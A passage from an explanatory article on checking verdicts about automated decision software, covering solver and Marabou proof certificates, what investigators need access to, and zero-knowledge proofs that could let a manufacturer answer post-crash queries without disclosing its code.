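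The solver cvc5 can write certificates in several formats, including one for Lean, the language of the Cedar proofs. Z3 can also produce proofs, in its own format. Soid returns only a verdict and any satisfying assignment, so an investigator who wanted a certificate would have to request it from the solver separately. The certificate should cover the translation of floating-point operations into bits. If the checker doesn't verify that step, a bug in it can go undetected.

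Komendantskaya explains that certificates also suit neural networks, because a mature network verifier is so large that proving it correct would be nearly infeasible, but its certificates can be simple. A certificate from the verifier Marabou is a tree of case splits, with a contradiction between linear constraints at the end of each branch. The tree for the braking network from the previous section would need only one split, at s = 0.

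Marabou's first checker was an ordinary C++ program, which raised the same doubts about bugs and rounding. Other researchers then wrote a checker and proved it correct in Imandra, a theorem prover that computes with exact numbers. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a perfect certificate shows only that the formula has no solution, not that the formula matches the car's software.

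### Getting access, and proving answers without it

Judson and colleagues assume that whoever controls the program gives the investigator access to it. To check the whole chain, an outside examiner needs:

- the program as it ran, with its libraries, settings and learned weights;
- the compiler version and options, and the type of processor;
- the logs, with the meaning and unit of each variable;
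- a way to run the original program, to confirm the solver's examples.

An owner may refuse to hand over the code, to protect trade secrets. A court could order disclosure to an expert who is bound by confidentiality.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might avoid disclosure altogether. Before putting a car on the road, the manufacturer would publish a *commitment*, a value that hides the program but matches no other. To answer a factual query after a crash, the manufacturer would prove that the committed program makes a certain decision on the logged inputs.

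A "would" query is harder because it covers many runs. The manufacturer could prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid certificate of unsatisfiability. It would also have to prove, without revealing the code, that the formula came from correct symbolic execution of the committed program. Otherwise, it could substitute a formula that gives the answer it wants.

The other obstacle is computing time. Producing a zero-knowledge proof of a general computation has often taken many thousands of times as much work as the computation itself. At a factor of 100,000, proving a one-millisecond decision would take about 100 seconds, which is acceptable after a crash. Proving a four-minute symbolic execution, as in the slowest crash queries, would take more than nine months on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

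The software that produces these proofs can also be wrong, and *Arguzz* (2025) is a tool for finding such bugs. The answers also reveal some information about the program. If an examiner can ask whether the lender would approve any applicant they choose, they can locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of its possible range with ten well-chosen questions. An owner would probably want to limit the number of questions, but an investigator needs to follow up on each answer freely.
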